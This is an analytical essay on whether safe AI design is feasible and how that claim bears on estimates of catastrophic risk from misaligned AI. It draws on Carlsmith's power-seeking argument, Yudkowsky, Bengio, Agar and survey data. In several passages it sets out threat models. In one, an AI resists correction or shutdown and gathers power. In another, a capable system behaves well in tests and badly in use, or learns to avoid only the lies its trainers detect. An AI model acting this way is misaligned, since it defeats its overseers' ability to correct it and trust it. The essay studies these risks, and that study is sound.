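# The feasibility of safe AI design and the risk from misaligned AI

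## The two claims and why they are set against each other

Researchers, philosophers and the heads of AI companies disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity, or even extinction. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI can be designed to be safe. Some people think engineers can build safe or even benevolent AI, and conclude that the danger is small. Others think safe design is so hard, perhaps impossible, that the danger is grave. Each side tends to take the other's claim as a denial of its own.

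Both claims appear in a 2016 exchange in *MIT Technology Review*. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had argued against the idea that superintelligent AI threatens humanity. His main target was *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses the word for an intellect far beyond the human level in virtually every field. Etzioni complained that such warnings often ignore the good that AI could do by preventing medical errors and car accidents. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They called the complaint nonsense and compared it to accusing nuclear engineers who study how a power station might melt down of ignoring the electricity it makes. The prospect of cheap electricity, on their analogy, is no reason to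 keep quiet about meltdowns or stop trying to prevent them. They added that the complaint fitted Bostrom especially badly because he expects a magnificent future if people succeed in controlling AI.

The feasibility claim is that people can design a safe or benevolent AI. The threat claim is that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals or dispositions conflict with what people want, is a serious danger. Etzioni's examples assume the feasibility claim without stating it, since a diagnostic program prevents medical errors only if it does what its makers intended. Dafoe and Russell argue for the threat claim. They see the danger in releasing, perhaps irreversibly, an optimiser more intelligent than the people who specified its objectives. But they do not deny the feasibility claim, and they invite readers to support work on the problem, much as nuclear engineers study meltdowns because they hope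 to build reactors that never have one.

Much of the exchange was about dates. Etzioni had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 67.5% of the 80 who answered chose "more than 25 years" and 25% chose "never". Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and so as no threat. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" and protested that this did not make him a sceptic. Russell and Dafoe pointed out that when Bostrom asked about harm directly, more than half of the highly cited AI researchers who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad.

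Etzioni later proposed that people watch for warning signs of very general AI, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors. A reader's notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, *new article from oren etzioni*, add that engineers will have to solve limited versions of the safety problem before such systems are in practical use. Whether those solutions would carry over to more general AI is, according to the notes, a separate debate. Sceptics who argue only about timing need not take a view on it. The feasibility claim matters to sceptics who accept that powerful AI may come but trust people to build it well.

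### Designs, systems and risk

A design is a way of building an AI system, as distinct from any particular system that somebody builds and runs. A capable AI is one that could cause a catastrophe for humanity if it acted to do so. A misaligned AI is one whose goals or dispositions lead it to act against what its makers or humanity want. Many misaligned systems are not capable in this sense. For example, a program that learns to recommend junk because people click on it may frustrate its makers, but it cannot cause a catastrophe.

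The threat claim concerns systems that are both. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual account of how such a system would cause harm. People find it hard to say exactly what they want, so they give the system a goal that differs from their real wishes, as King Midas did when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. Almost any goal gives the system reason to keep running and gather resources, because both help it achieve that goal. It may also improve its own abilities, perhaps quickly, until they far exceed human ones. When its makers notice the error and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists, and by then it is powerful enough to stop them.

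Risk here means the probability that misaligned AI causes a catastrophe. This excludes misuse, where the system does what its operator wants and the operator wants something terrible. The definition also doesn't settle how high the risk has to be before the threat counts as serious. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) describes three expert opinions on whether society might lose control of AI: that it is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. Two people could therefore both put the risk at 2% and disagree about the threat claim, because only one of them thinks a 2% chance of everyone dying is intolerable.

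"Safe", "benevolent" and "controllable" are often used interchangeably, but they mean different things. A design is safe if its systems would not cause a catastrophe, whether their goals, their limits or outside checks prevent it. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, was safe because it could only choose chess moves, not because it cared about people. Calling an AI benevolent is a stronger claim, because it means the AI wants what is good for people. A superintelligence that ran hospitals and farms because it cared about people, and that no human could overrule, would be benevolent but not controllable.

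People can direct, correct and stop a controllable AI, but they can also direct it to bad ends. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and others had a drug-discovery system generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. The system did what its users asked. Someone who says that "safe AI is possible" may mean any of these three properties, and evidence for one need not be evidence for the others.

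### The complaint against a kind master

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that even the benevolent AI that many people who worry about AI hope for would dominate us. He starts from a remark that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made in 1970 about computers taking control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow supposes that we are lucky and our owner is kind. He then applies an account of freedom from Philip Pettit, who works in the republican tradition of political philosophy. On Pettit's account, one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices that the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when nothing forces the stronger party to take account of the interests of those it affects.

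The key word is "capacity". A dog may be free to roam the house, but only as long as its owner allows it, however kind the owner is. The same is true of people living under a benevolent dictator.

Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only where those under it can contest it and, in the last resort, overthrow it, as citizens can overthrow a government. He applies this even to a friendly AI that would interfere only for people's good, or that would ask them first and carry out their wishes like a civil servant. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that it could defeat any attempt to overthrow it, which is why they want it to be friendly.

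Sparrow also considers a harder case, an AI guaranteed never to want to hurt anyone. He admits that this case strains republican intuitions, but he still argues that people live on the machine's sufferance as long as it could harm them if it wanted to. In his view, they would be free only if the machine were unable to turn against them. He doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he notes that locking in its motives would raise the risk that its fixed idea of human interests no longer matches people's real interests.

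How persuasive this argument is depends on how the reader understands freedom. A reader who thinks people are free so long as nobody actually obstructs them will see little loss in a benevolent AI that leaves them alone, and Sparrow himself allows that there might be circumstances in which people should accept the bargain. His objection to building a benevolent superintelligence would stand even if the probability of catastrophe were zero, so someone could accept it in full without raising their estimate of the risk from misaligned AI.

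### Who argues from which claim

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks it is effectively zero. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used a group of language models to extract both men's reasoning from their interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast.

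LeCun argues that the risk from misaligned AI is low because safe AI is feasible to design. In his view, people will develop AI gradually and find countermeasures along the way, as they have with earlier technologies. He also argues that a personal AI assistant will screen out manipulative AI as a spam filter screens out junk mail, and that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

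Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence is dangerous because it is so hard to control. To guarantee permanent control, he says, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug and keep it that way for a century or more, while the system keeps changing itself. Nobody has managed that with any complex program. Mathematical proof can make people nearly certain that software is correct, but never completely certain, and they could not try again after a mistake that ended humanity.

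The two men agree that extinction would be unacceptable, and they agree about the current state of the technology. Koçak and colleagues trace their disagreement to forecasts and beliefs about causes, such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. Across the podcast, the researchers found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, their models classified 82% of the pairs as contradictory, compared with 37% for the debate about jobs. Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts, and a language model made each of these judgements. Still, it is suggestive that speakers across all topics left about a third of their causal premises unstated, so the models had to supply them. "If people can design safe AI, a catastrophe is unlikely"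 is the kind of premise that speakers leave out.

Sceptics reach low risk by many roads, and only some of them run through safe design. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, collected sceptical arguments from articles, interviews and papers. Many of these say that superintelligence is far off or impossible, or that other problems matter more. The arguments that do rest on safety fall roughly along the lines of the definition above:

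- Outside checks come up most plainly in the claim that people can simply switch off a misbehaving AI, which Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy call "very common".
- Careful engineering is the ground for others. Minsky could not take the horror stories seriously, because he assumed that people would test an AI thoroughly before putting it to wide use. Rohin Shah, who himself works on AI safety, thought in 2019 that researchers would notice failures and correct them, and he gave a 90% chance that things go well by default.
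- Good motives are the basis of a further group, who expect compassion to come with intelligence, or who think people will shape machines to serve them as they bred dogs.

Swoboda and colleagues examined only the three arguments they believed to be most popular. Of these, the "Checkpoints for Intervention" argument comes closest to an inference from feasible safety. According to this argument, a superintelligence could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it needs, automated the economy, let it access weapons of mass destruction and failed to turn it off. People could choose otherwise at each point, so they can prevent the catastrophe. Steven Pinker gives the shortest version when he says that people should not build a malevolent, tamperproof Doomsday Computer. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans would not notice an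 AI that was exterminating them and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because of malicious use.

Neither work counts how often people make each argument, and both sets of authors reject the arguments they describe. Yampolskiy is also the pessimist in the podcast. The two collections show that inferring low risk from the feasibility of safety is a familiar argument made by prominent people, but they don't show that most sceptics rely on it.

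The nearest thing to a count comes from Field's survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning. About 35% agreed that people can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. These two beliefs were correlated with each other and with the belief that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, agreement with the first statement averaged 1.29 among the ten or so safety researchers in the sample and 2.93 among academics. Only a tenth of those Field approached took part, and the correlation doesn't show that anyone thought the risk was low because AIs can be turned off. Respondents may equally have trusted the off switch because they already thought the risk was low. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic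 risks, so at least a fifth of the sample must have believed both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them.

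## What each claim logically implies about the other

"AI can be made safe" and "AI is dangerous" sound like opposites, but neither sentence states how many designs it is about. Call a design capable if the systems built from it would be capable AI, and unsafe if it is not safe. There are then four things a person might mean:

- All capable designs are safe.
- No capable design is safe.
- Some capable designs are safe.
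- Some capable designs are unsafe.

"Some" means at least one, so a person who holds the third claim leaves open whether the rest are safe too.

Logicians have studied sentences of these four forms since Aristotle, usually with the help of a diagram called the square of opposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Traditional Square of Opposition* (1997) gives the standard definitions. Two claims are contradictories if they cannot both be true and cannot both be false. Contraries cannot both be true but can both be false, and subcontraries can both be true but cannot both be false. For capable designs, the pairs come out like this:

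| Pair of claims | Can both be true? | Can both be false? | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All are safe / some are unsafe | No | No | Contradictories |
| None is safe / some are safe | No | No | Contradictories |
| All are safe / none is safe | No | Yes | Contraries |
| Some are safe / some are unsafe | Yes | No | Subcontraries |

The feasibility claim is normally that some capable designs are safe. Of the views in the table, it refutes only the view that no capable design is safe. It is compatible with "some are unsafe", just as some mushrooms can be edible while others are poisonous. To refute "some are unsafe", a sceptic has to show that all capable designs are safe, which is a far bigger claim.

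A few sceptics make the stronger claim that a superintelligence would be friendly or harmless by default, for example because any sufficiently intelligent being would recognise the correct morals and adopt them. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments*, a forum post that sorts reasons for not worrying about superintelligence, calls these sceptics "Why-skeptics". If they are right, there are no unsafe designs to worry about. The post's "Solvabilists" start from the weaker claim that some designs are safe. That claim doesn't imply that researchers will solve the problem in time, that whoever leads the field can apply the solution without losing the lead, or that the race between developers won't spoil it, so Solvabilists have to add each of these claims separately.

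The post also cites a British poll. Among respondents who put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe below 1%, 35% said they did not believe AI would want to defeat humanity. This appears to support "all are safe", but the respondents may have been picturing only the AI they expect companies to build.

The number of possible minds is a reason to distrust claims that all of them, or none of them, have some property. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* supposes that building a mind involves at least a billion yes-or-no choices, which would allow at least two to the power of a billion designs. A claim about every design then has that many chances to be false, and a claim about at least one has that many chances to be true. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has warned about superintelligence for two decades, makes the same argument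 in Read the Sequences' *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* and advises against saying that all minds do something or that none do.

The large number of possible AI designs supports only a presumption that some are safe and some are not. The designs' chances of being safe are not independent, because a single reason can apply to all of them, just as every possible computer uses energy. A proof that intelligence brings kindness, or that control is impossible, would therefore override the presumption. Without such a proof, the presumption counts equally against the claim that all designs are safe and the claim that none are.

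### The assumption that capable designs exist

Most of the relations in the table hold only if at least one capable design exists. If none does, only the contradictories still relate as the table shows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Square of Opposition* illustrates why with unicorns. Modern logicians count both "all unicorns have horns" and "no unicorns have horns" as true, because there are no unicorns to refute either sentence. They count "some unicorns have horns" and "some unicorns do not have horns" as false, because each requires a unicorn to exist.

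As the last section noted, many sceptics think superintelligence is impossible. If they are right, and if only a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, then all capable designs are safe, but only because there are no capable designs. "No capable design is safe" would be true for the same reason. Such a sceptic disagrees with the threat claim for a reason that has nothing to do with safety.

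The assumption that some AI designs could cause a catastrophe is modest if it covers all possible designs. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out that there is no scientific reason to think humans are at the peak of intelligence, and that computers already surpass them at many specialised tasks. The assumption is less secure if it covers only designs in actual use, since people can dispute whether anyone has yet built a system able to cause a catastrophe. Medieval logicians used roses in winter as a stock example of a group that is empty now but will have members later.

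### From possible designs to built ones

People also shift, often without noticing, between three groups of designs. Possible designs are those that could exist. Feasible designs are the possible ones that people could find and afford in time, and built designs are the feasible ones that somebody actually uses. Whether a claim about one group carries over to another depends on its first word. The general rule appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers*, where it is a matter of what happens to a true sentence when its subject group grows or shrinks:

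- "All" and "no" claims carry over from a larger group to any smaller group inside it.
- "Some" claims carry over from a smaller group to any larger group around it.
- "Most" claims carry over in neither direction.

Bridges illustrate the first rule. No possible bridge can bear an unlimited load, so no existing bridge can. Software illustrates the second. If one program in use is secure, then secure software is possible, but a hospital can know that secure software is possible without knowing whether the program holding its patients' records is secure. What is true of most possible designs may also not be true of most designs that get built. Most ways of bolting girders together would produce something that falls down, yet most bridges that engineers build stay up.

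The threat claim is about what people will build. In its simplest form, it is that some capable design in actual use will be unsafe. Its contradictory is that every capable design in actual use will be safe. Inferring this from "some possible designs are safe" requires further reasons to think that people will build one of the safe designs and that nobody will build an unsafe one.

If no possible design for capable AI is safe, then any capable AI that someone builds will be unsafe. The pessimist needs no further premise for this inference, so a proof that safe design is impossible would settle more than a proof that it is possible. It would still leave open whether anyone will build capable AI.

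Even if every AI system built so far has been safe, it does not follow that every system built by next year will be. Next year's group will include new designs, and what is true of every member of a group need not be true of every member of a larger one. A safe record is still some evidence about new designs, especially if they resemble the earlier ones.

### Warnings with an "unless" in them

Many of the gravest warnings about AI are conditional. The best known is the title of a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they chose the "if" deliberately, and the last part of the book is about how people could avoid the outcome by stopping in time. The book's full warning, as quoted in a Lawfare review, covers any superintelligence built with "anything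 remotely like current techniques" and on anything like the present understanding of AI, so a safe design that used quite different techniques would not contradict it.

Yudkowsky was explicit about this three years earlier. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone, he writes that "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." If a textbook arrived from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. (An aligned system is the opposite of a misaligned one.)

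Yudkowsky draws a comparison with the history of neural networks. Researchers built them for decades with a complicated and fragile function called the sigmoid before they discovered and adopted one that works much better. The newer function is far simpler and returns its input or zero, whichever is larger. Yudkowsky fears that people will make their first dangerous attempt at superintelligence with the safety equivalent of sigmoids, and that they won't get a second attempt. He says he would accept an AI that did the necessary work with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, so his pessimism doesn't come from demanding perfection.

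One of the most pessimistic writers on the subject agrees that some possible AI designs are safe, but denies that people are on course to find one in time. A sceptic who replies that safe AI is possible is therefore making a point he already accepts.

Bengio's position has the same structure but is less certain. He writes that nobody currently knows how to make a superintelligence behave as its developers intend, but that someone could still discover a way. He thinks a system with the ability and the goal to kill people could be highly dangerous unless people find a way to prevent or counter it.

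A claim of the form "unless people solve alignment, disaster follows" is false only if they fail to solve it and disaster does not follow. Suppose a doctor says, "Unless you take this antibiotic, the infection will kill you." The patient would not contradict the doctor by replying that the antibiotic exists, and the warning would still be true if the patient took it and recovered. To refute the warning, the patient would have to skip the antibiotic and live, or produce good evidence that people in that condition usually do. Similarly, a reply that counts against a conditional warning about AI would have to claim that things will go well even if nobody solves alignment.

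The claim that disaster will follow unless alignment is solved does not imply that all will be well if it is solved. Bengio writes that even if people knew how to control a superintelligence, they would still lack the institutions to stop a person, company or government from abusing it.

The condition in some warnings is political rather than technical. MIRI states that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments intervene to halt development, and that its research leadership would put the probability above 90% without an aggressive near-term policy response. Learning that a safe design is feasible would contradict neither this statement nor the book's, but it might well give MIRI a reason to revise the probability.

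A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably and strong public support. More than 71,000 people have signed it. The first signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the political strategist Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Someone who believed that superintelligence could never be safe could consistently sign the statement, since for them the prohibition would just be permanent. But the wording suits people who think the condition might one day be met, and saying that it might be met is hardly disagreeing with them.

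A call for safety research comes closer to implying that safe AI is feasible. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if alignment is not solvable, the community working on it is not viable. The post complains that researchers tend to assert solvability confidently in a single sentence, sometimes backed by a loose analogy. But a call for research need not presuppose that its goal can be reached. People who fund the search for a vaccine need only believe that the chance of finding one justifies the money, and some research is worth doing to learn whether the goal is possible. Still, Bengio's call for a massive collective effort would make no sense from someone certain that it would fail or certain that there was no danger. The natural reading of a call for large-scale safety research is that the person making it takes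 both claims seriously.

### How one claim can bear on the other without implying it

The feasibility of safe AI design is relevant to the risk even if it does not imply whether a catastrophe will happen, just as rain clouds are a reason to take an umbrella even though they do not imply rain. Let S be the claim that a safe design is feasible, and let C be a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The risk is P(C), the probability of C, and P(C|S) is the probability of C given S.

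Either a safe design is feasible or it isn't. The overall risk is therefore an average of the risk in the two cases, weighted by how probable each case is:

P(C) = P(S) × P(C|S) + P(not S) × P(C|not S)

Since P(S) is 1 − P(not S), the first term on the right equals P(C|S) − P(not S) × P(C|S). Substituting that and moving P(C|S) to the left gives

P(C) − P(C|S) = P(not S) × [P(C|not S) − P(C|S)]

The left side is how much the estimated risk falls when an unsure person learns that a safe design is feasible. The right side is how much that person doubted feasibility beforehand, multiplied by how much difference feasibility makes to the risk (the term in square brackets).

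In an invented example, a person thinks there is a 0.2 probability that no safe design is feasible. They put the probability of catastrophe at 0.9 if none is feasible and at 0.2 if one is. Their overall risk is (0.2 × 0.9) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.34. If they learn that a safe design is feasible, they should lower it to 0.2. The drop of 0.14 equals 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.2), which matches the formula.

The same news has very different effects on people who start with different doubts, even if they agree about everything else:

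| Prior probability that no safe design is feasible | Risk before the news | Risk after the news | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.214 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 0.63 |

Someone who was already nearly sure that a safe design was feasible would barely change their estimate of the risk on learning S, because they had already taken it into account. The effect of S therefore depends on which grade of feasibility it refers to. If S meant only "possible in principle", Yudkowsky would be in the top row, and learning it would barely change his estimate. If S meant "people could find it and afford it in time", he would be much nearer the bottom row, and good evidence for S should change his estimate a great deal.

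Learning that safe design is infeasible can change a person's risk estimate more than learning that it is feasible. For the moderate optimist in the middle row, the estimate would rise from 0.34 to 0.90. This rise of 0.56 is four times the fall in the opposite case, because they had thought feasibility four times as likely as infeasibility.

On these numbers, a catastrophe would also prove little about feasibility. The total risk is 0.34, of which 0.16 comes from cases where a safe design is feasible. So even if the person knew that a catastrophe was coming, they should still think it 47% likely that a safe design is feasible.

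P(C|S), the probability of catastrophe given that a safe design is feasible, is still 0.20. Further evidence of feasibility cannot reduce it, because it already takes feasibility as given. The risk remains because people might never find the design or might mistake an unsafe one for it, and one company might use it while another decides that it costs too much. Bengio explains that companies might not build safe AI because safety and profit can conflict, as they did for drug companies in the days of thalidomide. Feasibility would imply that there will be no catastrophe only if P(C|S) were zero, which would require the premise that everybody who builds capable AI uses a safe design.

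Raising the figure of 0.9 to 1, so that disaster is certain if no safe design is feasible, requires a similar premise, that somebody will build capable AI anyway. People could instead decline to build it at all. Bengio grants that if the world's governments and companies could coordinate perfectly, solving alignment would not be strictly necessary, since they could agree to avoid any experiment with a real chance of producing uncontrolled AI. He does not think they are close to that.

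The formula also holds when the bracket is zero or negative. If catastrophe is equally likely whether or not a safe design is feasible, learning that one is feasible should not change the estimate of risk. If catastrophe is more likely when a safe design is feasible, perhaps because the prospect of safety leads people to build what they would otherwise have left alone, learning that one is feasible should raise the estimate. Suppose the person in the middle row came to think that infeasibility would frighten governments into a ban, and so cut P(C|not S) from 0.9 to 0.1. Their overall risk would be 0.18, and learning that a safe design was feasible would raise it to 0.20.

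## Grades of feasibility and their place in estimates of risk

Someone who says that safe AI is feasible may mean only that a safe design could exist, or may mean that people will find one, pay for it and use it everywhere. The possible meanings run from weak to strong:

- A safe design for capable AI could exist.
- People can find one in time, before somebody builds a capable AI that is unsafe.
- They can check that it is safe.
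- They can afford to use it.
- Everyone able to build capable AI uses it.
- It stays safe as its systems become more capable.

The whole list together would rule out a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Political philosophers face the same ambiguity when they argue about whether a reform is feasible. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a state of affairs is feasible if people could bring it about. They then treat feasibility as a relation between particular agents, the actions and outcomes they pursue, and their historical circumstances. A design that a rich government could build by 2040 may be infeasible for a start-up in 2027, so the claim that safe AI is feasible is incomplete unless it specifies for whom and by when.

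They propose two tests of feasibility. An outcome fails the categorical test if a hard constraint, such as a law of logic or physics, rules it out, as with a perpetual-motion machine. The comparative test ranks outcomes as more or less feasible by how probable they are given soft constraints, such as money, institutions and habits, which make things difficult but not impossible. A single world government passes the categorical test but is much less feasible than a new trade treaty on the comparative one.

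The categorical test applies to the yes-or-no question of whether a safe design could exist. The later items on the list are mostly matters of degree. A sceptic who shows that no law of nature forbids safe AI has answered the yes-or-no question but must still address the comparative one.

In *The Two-Dimensional Analysis of Feasibility*, Silva defends this account against several objections, including that it draws a false distinction between hard and soft constraints and that it ignores intentional action. The account also distinguishes what people can do now from what they could do after changing their circumstances. For example, a safe design that is too expensive today might become affordable if insurers refused to cover the alternatives.

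Some philosophers measure feasibility by how likely people would be to succeed if they tried. On that measure, universal use of a safe AI design could be highly feasible and still very improbable, because some companies would not try to adopt it.

### Finding a safe design and recognising it

The philosopher Nicholas Agar claims that controlling a superintelligence is more than barely possible. In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (2016), he concedes that nobody yet knows how to do it, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they can't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Even if nobody could yet make a battery good for 600 kilometres, engineers knew roughly where the improvement would come from, so a town planner could sensibly choose sites for charging stations on the assumption that it would come.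 By contrast, time travel may break no law of physics, but nobody knows even roughly how to fetch a live Tyrannosaurus from the Cretaceous, so it would not be sensible to start building a cage for one.

Agar puts the control of AI in the same class as the batteries because he expects machines to learn to act in the world gradually. IBM's Watson, which beat the best human players at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, could name Christchurch as New Zealand's second-largest city but could not plan a trip there. He expects early machine agents to be similarly clumsy, so that people notice and correct their bad behaviour. For example, if an AI built to study cancer formed the goal of causing it, somebody would question its recommendations of tobacco and sunbeds. Unlike parents raising a teenager, programmers can also rewrite a machine's code.

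He grants that people could do little about a superintelligence that had already formed the goal of exterminating them, but he is optimistic that no one will build one. He thinks the risk is low but not zero, and that the benefits of AI justify taking it. He opposes delaying AI research because he expects the solution to come from it.

Yudkowsky grants only the weakest claim on the scale, that a safe design could exist. He and Agar disagree mainly about how many attempts people will get. Agar expects plenty of chances to start again, while Yudkowsky thinks people will get no second chance after a failure with a sufficiently powerful system. They could both be right about the systems they have in mind. People may get many attempts with clumsy agents and only one with a superintelligence. The outcome would then depend on whether what they learn from the clumsy agents also applies to the superintelligence.

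A capable AI might have a reason to behave well in tests and badly in use, so its test results may not carry over as a battery's laboratory results carry over to the road. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that more capable systems will be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch. Visible failures could therefore become rarer without the systems becoming any safer. For example, training that penalises lying may teach a system to avoid only the lies that its trainers detect. People may also fail to solve a problem they have noticed. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus about climate change in the 1980s, but the problem is still getting worse.

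*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) partly agrees with the optimists. Safety may improve with more resources, as other AI capabilities do, and people will pay for it once AI systems do critical work. But markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI develops, so the essay warns against relying on them to make AI safe by default.

Agar's argument is convincing about flaws that weak systems reveal, but much less so about flaws that appear only in systems able to hide them. Battery engineers can also measure their progress in kilometres of range, but Agar offers no comparable measure for controlling AI.

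David Manheim, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe* (2023) that people can't sensibly call an AI safe until they have said what would make it unsafe. Engineers rate a metal rod for a certain load over a certain time and range of temperatures, and the rod either passes or fails. Language models have no such specification. Testers look for known faults, but nobody has specified which faults would disqualify a model from which uses. Manheim concludes that a model released without such a standard is unsafe.

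The conclusion goes too far. One commenter on the post objected that the same rod in the same car is equally safe whether or not a standard exists, although it would be foolish to use it without one. Another observed that people can talk about when a grizzly bear is safe even though there is no explicit standard for bears. In a reply that appears to be his, Manheim accepts the distinction between what is safe and what people know to be safe, and narrows his claim. He argues roughly that unless people can say in what specific ways a system might be unsafe, they can't claim that it is safe in those ways.

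The narrower claim is that nobody might have enough evidence to say a design is safe, even if a safe design exists and companies are already using it. Catastrophic failure is easy to define, because nearly everyone would agree that an AI that killed most of humanity was unsafe, but it is hard to find a test that would reveal the danger beforehand. Engineers can load sample rods until they break, but nobody can run the equivalent test on a superintelligence.

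### From near-certainty to one chance in five

The chances in this table are invented to illustrate the view of somebody who is almost sure that a safe design could exist and moderately optimistic about everything else. Each is the chance that a condition holds if all the conditions in the rows above it hold.

| Condition | Chance, given the rows above | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
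| A safe design could exist | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| People find one in time | 0.7 | 0.67 |
| They can check that it is safe | 0.7 | 0.47 |
| They can afford to use it | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| Everyone able to build capable AI uses it | 0.6 | 0.20 |

This person thinks each condition will probably hold if the earlier ones do, but gives only a 20% chance that they all will. Adding another condition, that the design stays safe as systems grow, with an 80% chance of holding, would reduce the total to 16%.

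If the person became certain that a safe design could exist, their estimate of the chance that everyone would use one would rise only from 20% to 21%. It would triple to 60% if they learned that people had found a safe design, checked it and could afford it.

The risk is lower than the remaining 80%, because people might never build capable AI, or they might stop an unsafe system before it did much harm. A company might also use a safe design by luck, without having checked that it was safe.

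There are also reasons to distrust long multiplications of this kind. Carlsmith warns that people struggle to imagine fully that the earlier steps have come true, so they treat the steps as less connected than they are. Slow progress in AI, for instance, would give people more time to find a safe design, check it and make it cheaper. Anyone who ignored this connection and estimated each chance separately would probably get a total that was too low. People may also hesitate to put any single step near 100%, so adding steps lowers the answer whatever the subject. Both errors make the outcome being divided into steps look less likely than it is. That outcome is safety in the table and catastrophe in the published estimates below.

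### Carlsmith's premise about difficulty

Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, which loosely means an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. His argument is about what he calls APS (advanced, planning, strategically aware) systems. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

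Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and each percentage assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Chance |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
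| Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. In a May 2022 note, he said his overall estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. He never claimed much precision, and when he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also compressed the argument into three premises, in case the number of steps was distorting the result, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, because he already knew the longer version's answer.

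The feasibility of safe design affects estimates of risk through the premise about difficulty, which compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build unsafe ones that people would still want to use. The premise could be false even if a safe design were very hard to find, if unsafe systems misbehaved so obviously in testing that nobody wanted to use them. It could also be true when people know how to build safe systems, if unsafe ones that looked just as good took far less work.

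Carlsmith expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power in any possible situation. But this premise is only about building one that behaves well in the situations it will actually meet, and people have some control over those situations and over the system's abilities. He is much less sure how hard that would be, so he gives the premise only a 40% probability.

If he had been certain that safe systems would be much harder to build, the product would have risen only to about 13%, because the figures further down the table already assume this and would not change. Most of the remaining probability would lie in APS systems not arriving by 2070 and in people containing the damage. A proof that no safe design is possible would establish more than his premise does, and would presumably raise the later figures too.

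If Carlsmith had been certain that the premise was false, the product of his probabilities would be zero, but some risk would remain. He describes his estimate as a lower bound because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. For example, somebody might accidentally release a system that nobody would have chosen to use. Carlsmith thought such cases might add a percentage point or two.

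Of Carlsmith's estimates, the 65% for building APS systems at all is the most likely to be outdated by later events. He encourages readers to substitute their own forecasts, and anyone who now considers such systems practically certain by 2070 would get an overall risk of about 8% from his other original numbers.

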